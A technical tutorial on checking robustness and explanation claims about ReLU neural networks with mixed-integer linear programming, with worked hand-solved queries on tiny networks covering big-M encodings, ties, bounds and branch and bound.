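# Checking Logical Entailment with Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Solvers for Neural Network Verification

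## Entailment, unsatisfiability and what a neural network adds

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set, usually an infinite one. The standard example is an image classifier, a network that takes the pixels of an image and gives the image a label. The goal is to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Testing cannot prove this, because a classifier can pass a million tests and still fail on the next image. People who look for failures tend to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ very little from an ordinary one but get a wrong label. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, recall that several defences against adversarial examples looked successful at publication,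 but a new class of attacks later defeated them.

A proof would rule out every attack of a given kind. One way to get a proof is to write the network, the set of inputs and the claim as constraints on numbers, and check whether the network and input constraints together entail the claim. For a large class of networks, a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a long-established kind of optimisation problem, can do this check.

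### Entailment between linear constraints

A linear constraint has the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ b, where the w's and b are fixed numbers and the x's are real-valued variables. Changing signs gives a constraint with ≥, pairing two inequalities gives =, and negating one gives a strict inequality (< or >). "And", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine constraints into larger formulas.

An assignment gives each variable a number. It satisfies a constraint if the constraint is true of those numbers, and it satisfies a set of constraints if it satisfies all of them. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, use this set as an illustration:

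- 2.5x₁ + 3.1x₂ ≥ 6
- x₁ = 1 or x₁ = 2
- if x₁ = 2 then x₂ ≤ 1.1

The assignment x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.05 satisfies all of it (the first sum comes to 8.255). The assignment x₁ = 2.3, x₂ = 1 does not, because 2.3 is neither 1 nor 2. A set is satisfiable if at least one assignment satisfies it and unsatisfiable if none does. People who work with solvers call such sets "feasible" and "infeasible".

Premises entail a conclusion G when every assignment that satisfies the premises also satisfies G. For example, the premises x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≥ 1 entail 2.5x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5, because they make the left side equal to 5 + x₂, which is at least 6.

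In this example, a line of algebra covers all the assignments at once. Nobody can do that by eye with thousands of variables. The premises entail G if and only if the premises together with not-G are unsatisfiable, so the usual method is to check for unsatisfiability instead.

To prove this, first suppose the premises entail G. Any assignment that satisfied the premises and not-G would also satisfy G. No assignment satisfies both G and not-G, so no such assignment exists. Now suppose instead that no assignment satisfies the premises and not-G together. Any assignment that satisfies the premises then fails not-G, so it satisfies G. The premises therefore entail G. The Open Logic Project's *Semantics of First-Order Logic*, a chapter of a free textbook, has the same proof for first-order logic in general.

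In the example, not-G is 2.5x₁ + x₂ < 5. With x₁ = 2 this becomes x₂ < 0, which contradicts x₂ ≥ 1, so the combined set is unsatisfiable and the entailment holds. If the conclusion had been 2.5x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7, its negation would be 2.5x₁ + x₂ < 7, and the assignment x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 would satisfy both the negation and the premises. That assignment is a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

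Verification papers often write the same thing with quantifiers. In the notation of *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, f is the network, P describes the inputs of interest and Q describes the desired behaviour. The claim that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for all x holds exactly when "P(x) and not Q(f(x))" is unsatisfiable. A solver can therefore check a claim about infinitely many inputs by searching for one input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Each call to a solver with the premises and the negated conclusion is called a query.

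If the claim is false, the query has a solution containing an input that anyone can run through the network to see the failure. The rules of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, rely on this. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the specification files define the counterexamples, so "unsatisfiable" means that a tool has proved the property. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves, ignoring whatever output the tool recorded. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. An "unsatisfiable" answer is much harder for a user to check, because it is a claim about everything the solver ruled out and comes with no comparably simple witness.

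### When the premises contradict each other

If the premises contradict each other, no assignment satisfies them, so none satisfies them together with not-G, whatever G is. Contradictory premises therefore entail every statement, including both G and not-G. This is called vacuous entailment, and a solver reports it as unsatisfiable, the same result it gives when consistent premises entail G.

Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a manual page for a smart contract verifier, gives a simple example of a rule that requires x > 2 and x < 1, then asserts f(x) = 2. The rule passes for any f. The contradiction is usually harder to spot. Dafny (2023), the project behind a programming language with a built-in verifier, describes a search routine whose specification guarantees a position strictly between a start and an end index. When a caller passes in 0 and 1, no whole number lies strictly between them,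 so the guarantee is contradictory, and the verifier accepts the assertion that a search for 43 in the list 42, 43 ended at 42.

With neural networks, the mistake can be a simple mismatch of units. Suppose one part of a script scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, but another part still uses the range 0 to 255 to define the region around a test image. One premise then requires a pixel to be at most 1, and another requires it to be at least 120. No value satisfies both, so the solver reports every robustness claim about that image as proved, probably very quickly.

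The safeguard is to check first that the premises alone have a solution. For networks this hardly needs a solver, because running the network on any input from the region gives a value for every neuron. Those values must satisfy all the premises, and if they violate any, the encoding is wrong. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) includes this requirement in its definition of an explanation, which must be consistent with the network as well as entail the prediction. The condition always holds in that setting because the method starts from a real input, and dropping premises from a satisfiable set cannot make it unsatisfiable.

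An encoding can pass the check on one input and still contain errors. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(x, 0) for x between 0 and 1, and someone adds the mistaken premise y ≤ 0.5. The premises are satisfiable, for example at x = 0.3, but they entail y ≤ 0.6, which is false for the real neuron at x = 0.9. The mistaken premise has excluded every input above 0.5. Checking many inputs, including some from the edges of the region, is more likely to catch this kind of error.

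### ReLU networks

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer of a classifier usually omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, o₁, …, oₖ. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

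Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by replacing each oᵢ with exp(oᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exp(oⱼ). Softmax is not linear and would be hard to encode, but a claim about the predicted class doesn't need it. The exponential function is increasing and every class has the same denominator, so the highest score becomes the highest probability. A claim about the probability itself, such as "the first class has probability at least 0.9", reduces to a linear constraint when there are two classes (o₁ − o₂ ≥ ln 9), but not when there are three or more.

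Once the input is fixed, the weights determine every other value in the network, so the premises that describe the network tie the scores to the input without restricting which inputs are allowed. Weighted sums are linear, but the ReLU, y = max(x, 0), adds an "or" to the logic: either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0. Each case is linear. Most of the difficulty of verification comes from the number of combinations of cases, which can reach 2ⁿ for n neurons, or more than a million for n = 20.

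The approach also works for layers other than plain ReLU layers. Tjeng and colleagues point out that convolution and average pooling are linear, that batch normalisation is linear after training, and that maximum pooling is piecewise linear, so it too splits into finitely many linear cases. The approach can handle smooth functions in the hidden layers, such as the sigmoid, only if they are approximated.

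### Three kinds of claim

Below, i is the class the claim is about and j is any other class. The premises in every row include the constraints that describe the network.

| Claim | Further premises | Conclusion | Negated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Each input value lies within ε of its value in a given example, and within its valid range | oᵢ > oⱼ for every j | oᵢ ≤ oⱼ for at least one j |
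| Output limit | Each input lies in a stated range | o₁ ≤ t | o₁ > t |
| "These features suffice" | The listed features keep their values; the others may take any value in their ranges | oᵢ > oⱼ for every j | oᵢ ≤ oⱼ for at least one j |

Robustness is the claim from the opening paragraph, with ε as the largest change allowed to any pixel. Tjeng and colleagues take i to be the true label, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts as its own counterexample. If i is instead the class the network predicted, the claim is only that the prediction is stable, right or wrong. Tjeng and colleagues search for an input on which the true label scores strictly less than some other class, so an exact tie is not a counterexample, but the version in the table counts a tie as a failure.

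The negated conclusion for robustness is an "or" over all the rival classes, and MILP has no "or". Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, express it with a binary variable qⱼ for each rival. They add the constraints "if qⱼ = 1 then oᵢ ≤ oⱼ" and require the q's to sum to at least 1, so at least one rival's output oⱼ must match or exceed the predicted class's output oᵢ. A separate query for each rival would also work, since an "or" is unsatisfiable exactly when each of its parts is.

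Output limits suit networks whose output is a quantity, such as a steering angle that must not exceed some value t. The negation o₁ > t is a strict inequality, which MILP constraints cannot express, so in practice one checks o₁ ≥ t instead. If that is unsatisfiable, the output stays strictly below t on the whole region, which is slightly stronger than the required o₁ ≤ t.

"These features suffice" is a claim about why a network made a particular prediction. Queiroz and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of 5,000, a job, a good loan history and an age of 30, whom the network approves. Someone may suspect that the job and the loan history alone were enough. The premises then fix those two features and let income and age take any value in their ranges, and the conclusion is that approval still has the highest score. Unlike in a robustness query, income and age can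 be very far from the original applicant's. The answer also depends on the ranges, because two features that suffice for ages 18 to 70 may not suffice for ages 18 to 100.

Adding premises never invalidates an entailment, and this applies to all three kinds of claim. A proof of robustness for ε = 0.1 therefore covers every smaller ε, and if two features are sufficient, they remain sufficient when any third is added.

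None of the three requires a classifier to be correct on all images of a cat, because nobody can write "this is an image of a cat" as linear constraints. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) makes the related point that most attempts to specify correctness rely on the idea of a data manifold, the distribution of inputs that a network will meet in use. A box of radius ε around a known example is a workable substitute for a small part of this manifold, but it also contains images that no camera would produce, and the property must hold for those too.

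### MILP and its relatives

A mixed-integer linear program consists of linear constraints over variables, some of which must be whole numbers, and usually a linear objective to minimise or maximise. Binary variables, which are restricted to 0 and 1, are the most useful whole-number variables here because they can represent a choice between cases. For example, "x₁ = 1 or x₁ = 2" becomes x₁ = 1 + a, where the variable a is binary. A binary variable can encode the two cases of a ReLU in a similar way. Many solvers also directly accept indicator constraints, such as the "if qⱼ = 1" conditions above.

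Solving a MILP without an objective only means checking whether some assignment satisfies the constraints, so it is a satisfiability problem and can serve as an entailment query. An objective can still be useful, because a single minimisation can settle a claim for every threshold. For example, the minimum of 2.5x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≥ 1 is 6, so these constraints entail 2.5x₁ + x₂ ≥ t for every t up to 6 and for no larger t.

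Logicians have developed other solvers for such questions. A SAT solver decides formulas whose variables are only true or false, so it cannot reason about weights and scores directly. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines true-or-false reasoning with a theory such as linear arithmetic over the reals, and it accepts "or" and "if … then" between inequalities directly. SMT and MILP solvers can decide the same ReLU queries. In tests from 2017 and 2018, Tjeng and colleagues and Ignatiev and colleagues each found MILP faster on their own problems, but newer tools combine the two approaches. NeuralSAT, which took second place at VNN-COMP 2025, organises its search like an SMT solver and, according to Kaulen and colleagues, calls the commercial optimiser Gurobi to solve the linear programs within that search.

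A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but not complete. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses one that computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, from the ranges of the inputs. The computed range always contains the true one but may be wider. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the method uses only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, so it puts the output between −1 and 1 and cannot prove that the output is at most 0.5.

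A MILP query keeps the link between the two neurons and proves the claim. In exact arithmetic, with a correct encoding, the method is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. However, completeness guarantees an answer only if the solver has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some queries open, just as an incomplete one does, although its user can settle more of them by raising the limit.

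## Writing the query by hand for a two-input network

Gomes and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to solve on paper. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. Input x₁ lies between 0 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The network computes:

- y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- o₁ = y₁ + y₂
- o₂ = y₁ − y₂

For the input x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.2, the hidden neurons receive 0.9 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the outputs are o₁ = 1.4 and o₂ = 0.4. The network predicts class 1.

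Subtracting the outputs gives o₁ − o₂ = 2y₂. Since y₂ is a ReLU output, it is never negative, so class 2 never scores higher than class 1. Class 1 scores higher when x₁ > x₂, and the two classes tie when x₁ ≤ x₂. These facts make it easy to check every answer below without a solver.

### Bounds on the hidden neurons

The encoding needs pre-activation bounds, which are proven lower and upper limits, l and u, on the sum a neuron receives before the ReLU. The first neuron's sum ranges from 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, and the second's from 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. These limits are exact because the two inputs vary independently. Tjeng and colleagues use the same fact in their verifier, so it never runs a slower method on the first layer.

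The same arithmetic gives looser limits in the next layer. Adding the ranges of y₁ (0.2 to 1.2) and y₂ (0 to 0.5) puts o₁ between 0.2 and 1.7, but its true maximum is 1.4. It can't reach 1.7 because y₁ = 1.2 requires x₂ = 0.5, while y₂ = 0.5 requires x₂ = 0.2.

A neuron is stable if its bounds show that the ReLU is always on or always off. The first neuron is stable because its sum is at least 0.2, so it needs only the equation y₁ = x₁ + x₂. A neuron with u ≤ 0 would also be stable, with y = 0. The second neuron is unstable because its sum can have either sign, so the encoding needs a binary variable to choose between the two cases.

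### The big-M form

Write x for the sum a neuron receives and y for its output. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable neuron with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a

Suppose a = 1. The third inequality becomes y ≤ x, and together with the first it gives y = x. The second then requires x ≥ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ u, which excludes nothing because x never exceeds u.

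When a = 0, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ 0, and together with the second it gives y = 0. The first then requires x ≤ 0. The third becomes x ≥ l, which again excludes nothing.

So a is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and the sign of x determines which value is possible. When x = 0, a can take either value, and y = 0 in both cases.

For the second neuron, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the inequalities are:

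- y₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂
- y₂ ≥ 0
- y₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 0.5(1 − a)
- y₂ ≤ 0.5a

The last two are big-M constraints, which a binary variable switches off by adding a large enough constant, traditionally written M. In *Choosing "Big M" Values*, Paul Rubin (2018) complains that textbooks use the same huge M everywhere, and recommends a separate value for each constraint, as small as correctness allows. Using −l in one inequality and u in the other follows that advice. Tjeng and colleagues report that three earlier verifiers used the larger of the two in both inequalities. That is still correct, but an unnecessarily large constant tends to make the solver's search harder.

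### The form with a slack variable

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, start from a different idea. They write the neuron's sum as a positive part y minus a negative part s, which they require to be at least 0. The variable s is a slack variable, and a binary variable z decides which part must vanish:

- x = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1 then y ≤ 0
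- if z = 0 then s ≤ 0

The "if … then" lines are indicator constraints. The variable z has the opposite meaning to a. When z = 1, the ReLU is off, so y = 0 and s = −x. When z = 0, y = x and s = 0.

Without z, the first line would allow wrong outputs. At the input (0.7, 0.2), the second neuron's sum is 0.5, and the correct split is y₂ = 0.5 and s = 0. But y₂ = 0.8 and s = 0.3 also satisfy the equation, and would make o₁ = 1.7. A solver checking whether o₁ can exceed 1.5 would then report a counterexample that the real network never produces.

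Minimising y + s would push the smaller part down to 0, but Fischetti and Jo reject this fix because the objective would also affect the choice of input. In this network, the solver could reach a minimum of 0 by setting x₁ = x₂, whatever the query was. Requiring y times s to be 0 would be correct, but a product of two variables isn't linear.

The indicator form can be converted into the big-M form. According to Fischetti and Jo, a solver may replace the indicator constraints with y ≤ M⁺(1 − z) and s ≤ M⁻z if it can find finite upper bounds M⁺ and M⁻ on y and s. Substituting M⁺ = u, M⁻ = −l, s = y − x and z = 1 − a gives the big-M inequalities y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a) and, from s ≥ 0, y ≥ x.

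Many users never write either form themselves. Gurobi's *Constraints*, a chapter of the solver's manual, describes a built-in constraint that sets one variable to the maximum of several others and a constant, so a user can enter y = max(x, 0) directly. The manual translates that constraint into simpler parts, again using slack variables, and adds binary variables that force one of the slacks to be 0. For a ReLU, the two slacks are Fischetti and Jo's s and the output y.

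### Size, and what each form needs from the bounds

Carvalho and colleagues give formulas for the size of a complete query in each form. In the table, n is the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons and k the number of classes. A two-sided range counts as one constraint. The formulas count every neuron as unstable and include k − 1 binary variables for the negated conclusion. The hand-written query omits the stable neuron's binary variable and needs none for the negated conclusion, because there is only one rival class.

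| | Big-M form | Fischetti–Jo form |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous variables | n + k + N | n + k + 2N |
| Binary variables | N + k − 1 | N + k − 1 |
| Constraints | n + 2k + 4N | n + 2k + 5N |
| This network, by the formulas | 6 continuous, 3 binary, 14 constraints | 8 continuous, 3 binary, 16 constraints |
| This network, written by hand | 6 continuous, 1 binary, 10 constraints | 7 continuous, 1 binary, 11 constraints |

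The big-M form has one fewer continuous variable and one fewer constraint per neuron, but Carvalho and colleagues found that computing explanations took a similar amount of time with both forms. Both forms use the same number of binary variables. In this example, removing the stable neuron's binary variable simplifies the problem more than changing the form does.

The big-M form needs finite, valid bounds l and u, where valid means that no allowed input takes the neuron's sum outside them. The indicator form is correct without bounds, which Ignatiev and colleagues give as a reason for choosing it.

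In practice the difference is smaller. A solver that converts indicator constraints has to find its own bounds, and Fischetti and Jo warn that these can be too loose. They therefore compute tighter bounds beforehand and add them to the model. Carvalho and colleagues' version of the form also includes explicit upper limits on y and s. Any such limit, if wrong, is as harmful as it would be in the big-M form.

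### Two queries about one prediction

The network predicts class 1 for the input (0.7, 0.2). Would either input value alone have been enough for that prediction?

Take x₁ first. The premises are the network's constraints, x₁ = 0.7, and x₂ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The conclusion is o₁ > o₂, so the query adds o₁ ≤ o₂. Because o₁ − o₂ = 2y₂, this amounts to y₂ ≤ 0. There are two cases:

- If a = 1, then y₂ = 0.7 − x₂, which is at least 0.2. This contradicts y₂ ≤ 0.
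- If a = 0, then 0.7 − x₂ must be at most 0, so x₂ would have to be at least 0.7. Its maximum is 0.5.

Neither case has a solution, so the query is infeasible and x₁ = 0.7 entails class 1. A solver minimising o₁ − o₂ would return 0.4, at x₂ = 0.5, where the outputs are 1.4 and 1.0.

This query doesn't need the binary variable if we recompute the bounds after fixing x₁. The second neuron's sum is then between 0.2 and 0.5, so the neuron is stable. Gomes and colleagues show that intervals alone are enough to answer the query, because o₁ is between 1.1 and 1.7, o₂ is between 0.4 and 1.0, and these ranges don't overlap.

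Now fix x₂ = 0.2 and let x₁ take any value from 0 to 0.7. The query again adds o₁ ≤ o₂:

- If a = 0, then y₂ = 0 and x₁ is at most 0.2. Every such x₁ satisfies the query.
- If a = 1, then y₂ = x₁ − 0.2, which must be both at least 0 and at most 0. Only x₁ = 0.2 works.

The query is feasible, and a solver might return x₁ = 0.1. The hidden neurons then receive 0.3 and −0.1, and both outputs are 0.3. So x₂ = 0.2 does not entail o₁ > o₂. Interval bounds could not have settled the question, because they give o₁ a lower limit of 0.2 and o₂ an upper limit of 0.9.

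### Ties and strict inequalities

Every solution of that query, including the counterexample, is a tie. Whether a tie should count as a failure depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Many implementations return whichever of the highest-scoring classes is listed first. If class 1 is listed first, this network predicts class 1 for every input, so x₂ = 0.2 is sufficient to guarantee class 1, although no information about the input is needed. If class 2 is listed first, the network predicts class 2 whenever x₁ ≤ x₂, which covers exactly half the area of the input region.

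The verification literature doesn't treat ties consistently. Tjeng and colleagues describe a network as robust if the probability of the true label "exceeds that of every other label", so a tie violates robustness. Their query, however, checks only for strict violations. With x₂ = 0.2 and x₁ free, the claim is false under their description, but the strict query finds no solution, so the claim counts as proved.

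*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) defines robustness as requiring the class with the maximum score to be the target class, but doesn't specify what happens when two classes share the maximum. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which specifies a standard language for writing such queries, makes the exact meaning of a comparison depend on the number system used for the network. How ties are handled hardly matters for most trained networks, since exact ties usually occur only on thin boundaries between classes, but it matters a lot in an example like this one, where a whole region ties.

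A MILP solver won't accept the strict query anyway. A Gurobi support article gives two reasons. First, a strict constraint can leave an optimisation problem without an optimum. In this network, with x₂ = 0.2, class 1 has the higher score for every x₁ above 0.2, so there is no smallest x₁ at which it does. Second, solvers work with rounded numbers and tolerances, so they cannot reliably distinguish x < a from x ≤ a. The user has to replace the strict constraint with a non-strict one, and there are two ways to do it.

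The first is to weaken o₁ < o₂ to o₁ ≤ o₂, as with the output limits earlier, so that an infeasible result still proves the claim. However, the solver may then return a solution that is only a tie, with o₁ = o₂. If ties are harmless in the application, the claim may be true despite this apparent counterexample.

The second option is to add a margin, for example o₁ ≤ o₂ − 0.001. Any solution is then a real violation rather than a tie, but an infeasible result shows only that class 2 never wins by 0.001 or more. If the second output had a bias of 0.0005, class 2 would win by 0.0005 on every input with x₁ ≤ x₂. The query with the margin would still be infeasible, and taking that as proof that class 1 always wins would be wrong for half of the input region. Weakening the inequality is therefore the safe choice for a proof.

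Minimising o₁ − o₂ avoids the choice and is often better. With x₂ = 0.2, the minimum is 0 for the original network, so the outputs can tie but there is no strict violation. For the network with the extra bias, the minimum is −0.0005, which reveals the violation. Rounding can still make values this small unreliable.

Margins are useful for finding convincing failures. Fischetti and Jo look for small changes to an image of a digit that make a network classify it as a particular wrong digit, and they require the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than any other. Even if no image met this condition, the network could still misclassify some images by a smaller margin.

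A margin can also make a result conservative. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) widens an explanation such as "x₁ = 0.7" into a range of values. To find the lower end, the solver searches for the highest x₁ up to 0.7 at which the prediction can fail. In this network that value is 0.5, because x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 gives a tie at 1.0. The method then adds a small amount ε, so the range runs from 0.5 + ε to 0.7. This is slightly shorter than it could be, but class 1 wins outright for every value in the range.

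### Three or more classes

If the network has a third output that always equals 0.5, the scores for (0.7, 0.2) are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The conclusion that class 1 has the highest score now means "o₁ > o₂ and o₁ > o₃", so its negation is "o₁ ≤ o₂ or o₁ ≤ o₃".

With Carvalho and colleagues' binary variables, or selectors, this becomes:

- if q₂ = 1 then o₁ ≤ o₂
- if q₃ = 1 then o₁ ≤ o₃
- q₂ + q₃ ≥ 1

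With x₂ = 0.2 and x₁ = 0.22, the scores are 0.44, 0.4 and 0.5. Only class 3 scores higher than class 1, so the only solution for this input is q₂ = 0, q₃ = 1. At x₁ = 0.1, the scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and either selector or both may be 1. Setting q₂ = 1 forces o₁ ≤ o₂, but setting q₂ = 0 does not force o₁ > o₂.

Carvalho and colleagues also give a version without indicator constraints, in which each rival j gets the inequality

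o₁ − oⱼ ≤ (U₁ − Lⱼ)(1 − qⱼ)

Here U₁ is an upper bound on o₁ and Lⱼ is a lower bound on oⱼ. When qⱼ = 1, the right side is 0, so o₁ ≤ oⱼ. When qⱼ = 0, the inequality only requires o₁ − oⱼ ≤ U₁ − Lⱼ, which always holds if the bounds are valid. With the exact output ranges, the constants U₁ − Lⱼ are 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 for class 2 and 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 for class 3. The looser interval bounds give 2.0 and 1.2, which are also correct. This version therefore needs bounds on the outputs as well as the hidden neurons.

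Tjeng and colleagues encode the maximum of the rivals' scores as a variable, m, and compare the true label's score with it. Their constraints make m at least every rival's score and, using binary variables that sum to 1, at most the score of one rival. A query that looks for o₁ ≤ m needs only the upper bound on m, because o₁ is then at most that rival's score. Selectors essentially apply this upper bound to o₁ directly, without the variable m.

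Bounds can also rule out a rival output before the solver starts. With x₁ = 0.7, the interval method gives o₁ ≥ 1.1, o₂ ≤ 1.0, and o₃ = 0.5. Both rivals are always below o₁, so neither needs a selector and no query is necessary.

The user can instead run a separate query for each rival. With x₂ = 0.2, the query against class 2 has solutions for x₁ from 0 to 0.2, and the query against class 3 has solutions for x₁ from 0 to 0.25. A solution to either query disproves the claim, so the user can stop after the first.

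Proving a true claim requires solving all the queries, which means nine for a classifier of ten digits. But each query is simpler, the queries can run in parallel, and minimising o₁ − oⱼ gives the smallest lead of class 1 over class j.

### How a wrong bound hides a counterexample

The big-M form works only if the bounds are valid, because some of its inequalities are meant to exclude nothing. When a = 0, the third inequality reduces to x ≥ l, so if l is too high, it excludes inputs that the network accepts. If someone types −0.05 instead of −0.5 for the second neuron's lower bound, the constraints exclude every input with x₁ − x₂ below −0.05, including the counterexample x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.2. The second query still gives the right answer, but only because the ties with x₁ between 0.15 and 0.2 still satisfy the constraints.

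Reusing an old bound can be worse, because it can hide a real counterexample. In the first query, with x₁ = 0.7, the second neuron's output y₂ is at least 0.2. Suppose a program stores this bound to help the solver and doesn't remove it before the second query, in which x₁ is free. The negated conclusion o₁ ≤ o₂ requires y₂ ≤ 0, which contradicts the stored bound. The solver correctly reports that these constraints are infeasible, so the program reports that x₂ = 0.2 suffices for class 1, even though x₁ = 0.1 is a counterexample.

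Running the network on an input where x₁ is close to or below x₂ would reveal this mistake, but running it on the original input would not, since y₂ = 0.5 there and the stored limit holds. Gomes and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding the tightened bounds after each query and restoring the original ones.

Their printed example nevertheless contains a bound that is too tight. With x₂ = 0.2 and x₁ free, they give o₁ an upper limit of 1.0 and use it in the solver's constraints. By their own interval rules the limit should be 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and o₁ reaches 1.4 at the input they are explaining, (0.7, 0.2). This looks like a slip in the text, not a fault in the method, and it doesn't affect the query they discuss, whose solutions all have x₁ at most 0.2. It would affect a query about whether o₁ stays below 1.2 whenever x₂ = 0.2. The limit excludes every x₁ above 0.5, so the solver would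 wrongly answer yes, although the original input is a counterexample.

Bounds that are too loose slow the solver down, while bounds that are too tight can make its answer wrong, which is harder to notice. When a solver wrongly calls a model infeasible, Rubin advises inserting a solution known to be valid and checking which constraint it violates. In verification, though, the user usually doesn't know whether a solution exists, because the query is meant to determine that. Rubin discusses a similar difficulty, in which too small an M removes the best solution but leaves others. The only remedy he knows is to find a better solution by another method, using a model that doesn't contain the suspect constants. In neural network verification, the network itself can always serve as that model. An attack that searches for failures by running the network uses no bounds, and a single failure inside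 the region shows that the encoding is wrong.

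## How a solver decides a query: branch and bound on a one-input network

For the two-input network, trying both values of one binary variable settled each query. With 50 unstable neurons there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of values, about a million billion, so a solver must rule out many at once. Branch and bound does this by solving an easier problem that covers all the combinations still open. If the easier problem has no solution, none of those combinations has one.

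### A query that needs branching

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and an output that also uses the input directly:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- o = h₁ − h₂ − x

When x is positive, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. When x is negative, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x. The output is 0 either way, so the claim o ≤ 0.25 is true. Interval arithmetic can't prove it, because the separate ranges of h₁, h₂ and x allow o to be as high as 1 − 0 + 1 = 2.

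The query adds the negated conclusion, weakened as before to o ≥ 0.25. Both neurons receive sums between −1 and 1, so both are unstable, and the big-M form needs two binary variables:

- h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁, h₁ ≤ a₁
- h₂ ≥ −x, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ −x + 1 − a₂, h₂ ≤ a₂

### The LP relaxation

The LP relaxation is the linear program that remains when a₁ and a₂ may take any value from 0 to 1. It contains no choices between cases, and solvers routinely handle linear programs with many thousands of variables. Every solution of the query also satisfies the relaxation, so an infeasible relaxation proves the claim. A feasible relaxation doesn't disprove the claim, because the relaxation also allows values that the network never produces.

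For the first neuron, adding the two upper limits on h₁ cancels a₁ and leaves 2h₁ ≤ x + 1. With x on the horizontal axis and h₁ on the vertical axis, the relaxation allows a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The ReLU follows two of its sides, flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (1, 1). The third side is the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and the relaxation allows all the points between that line and the ReLU, even though the ReLU can't produce them. The error is largest at x = 0, where the ReLU gives 0 but the relaxation allows values up to 0.5.

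With general bounds l and u, the corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the error at x = 0 is −lu/(u − l). Bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 would reduce the error to 0.25, while bounds of −1,000 and 1,000 would raise it to 500. Loose bounds are valid, but they slow a solver down because they increase this error. Tjeng and colleagues point out that an earlier verifier, by Ehlers, used the same triangle to approximate a ReLU.

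In the relaxation, o is at most 0.5. Since h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, o is at most 0.5 − x/2 − h₂. Since h₂ is at least 0 and at least −x, it is at least their average, −x/2, so o ≤ 0.5. The relaxation reaches this value at x = 0, with h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0 and a₁ = 0.5.

So the relaxation has solutions with o ≥ 0.25, and the claim is still undecided. The solution at x = 0 isn't a counterexample, because the real network outputs 0 there.

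A better relaxation of the individual neurons would not help. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) prove in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that the big-M form is "ideal" for a ReLU with a single input, meaning that the binary variable is 0 or 1 at every corner of its relaxation. They also warn that such properties may be lost when neurons are combined, as happens here. The point (0, 0.5) is the midpoint of the upper side of the first neuron's triangle, so it is not a corner of that triangle. The second neuron adds a kink at x = 0, which makes this point a corner of the combined problem.

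### Branching on a₁

The solver now splits the problem on a₁, whose value of 0.5 is not allowed in the original query.

If a₁ = 1, the constraints force h₁ = x, so the output is x − h₂ − x = −h₂, which is at most 0. If a₁ = 0, the constraints force h₁ = 0, so the output is −h₂ − x, which is also at most 0 because h₂ ≥ −x. The output therefore cannot reach 0.25 in either branch.

| Node | Highest o in the relaxation | Result for the query o ≥ 0.25 |
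|---|---|---|
| Root, nothing fixed | 0.5 | Feasible with a₁ fractional, so branch |
| a₁ = 1 | 0 | Infeasible |
| a₁ = 0 | 0 | Infeasible |

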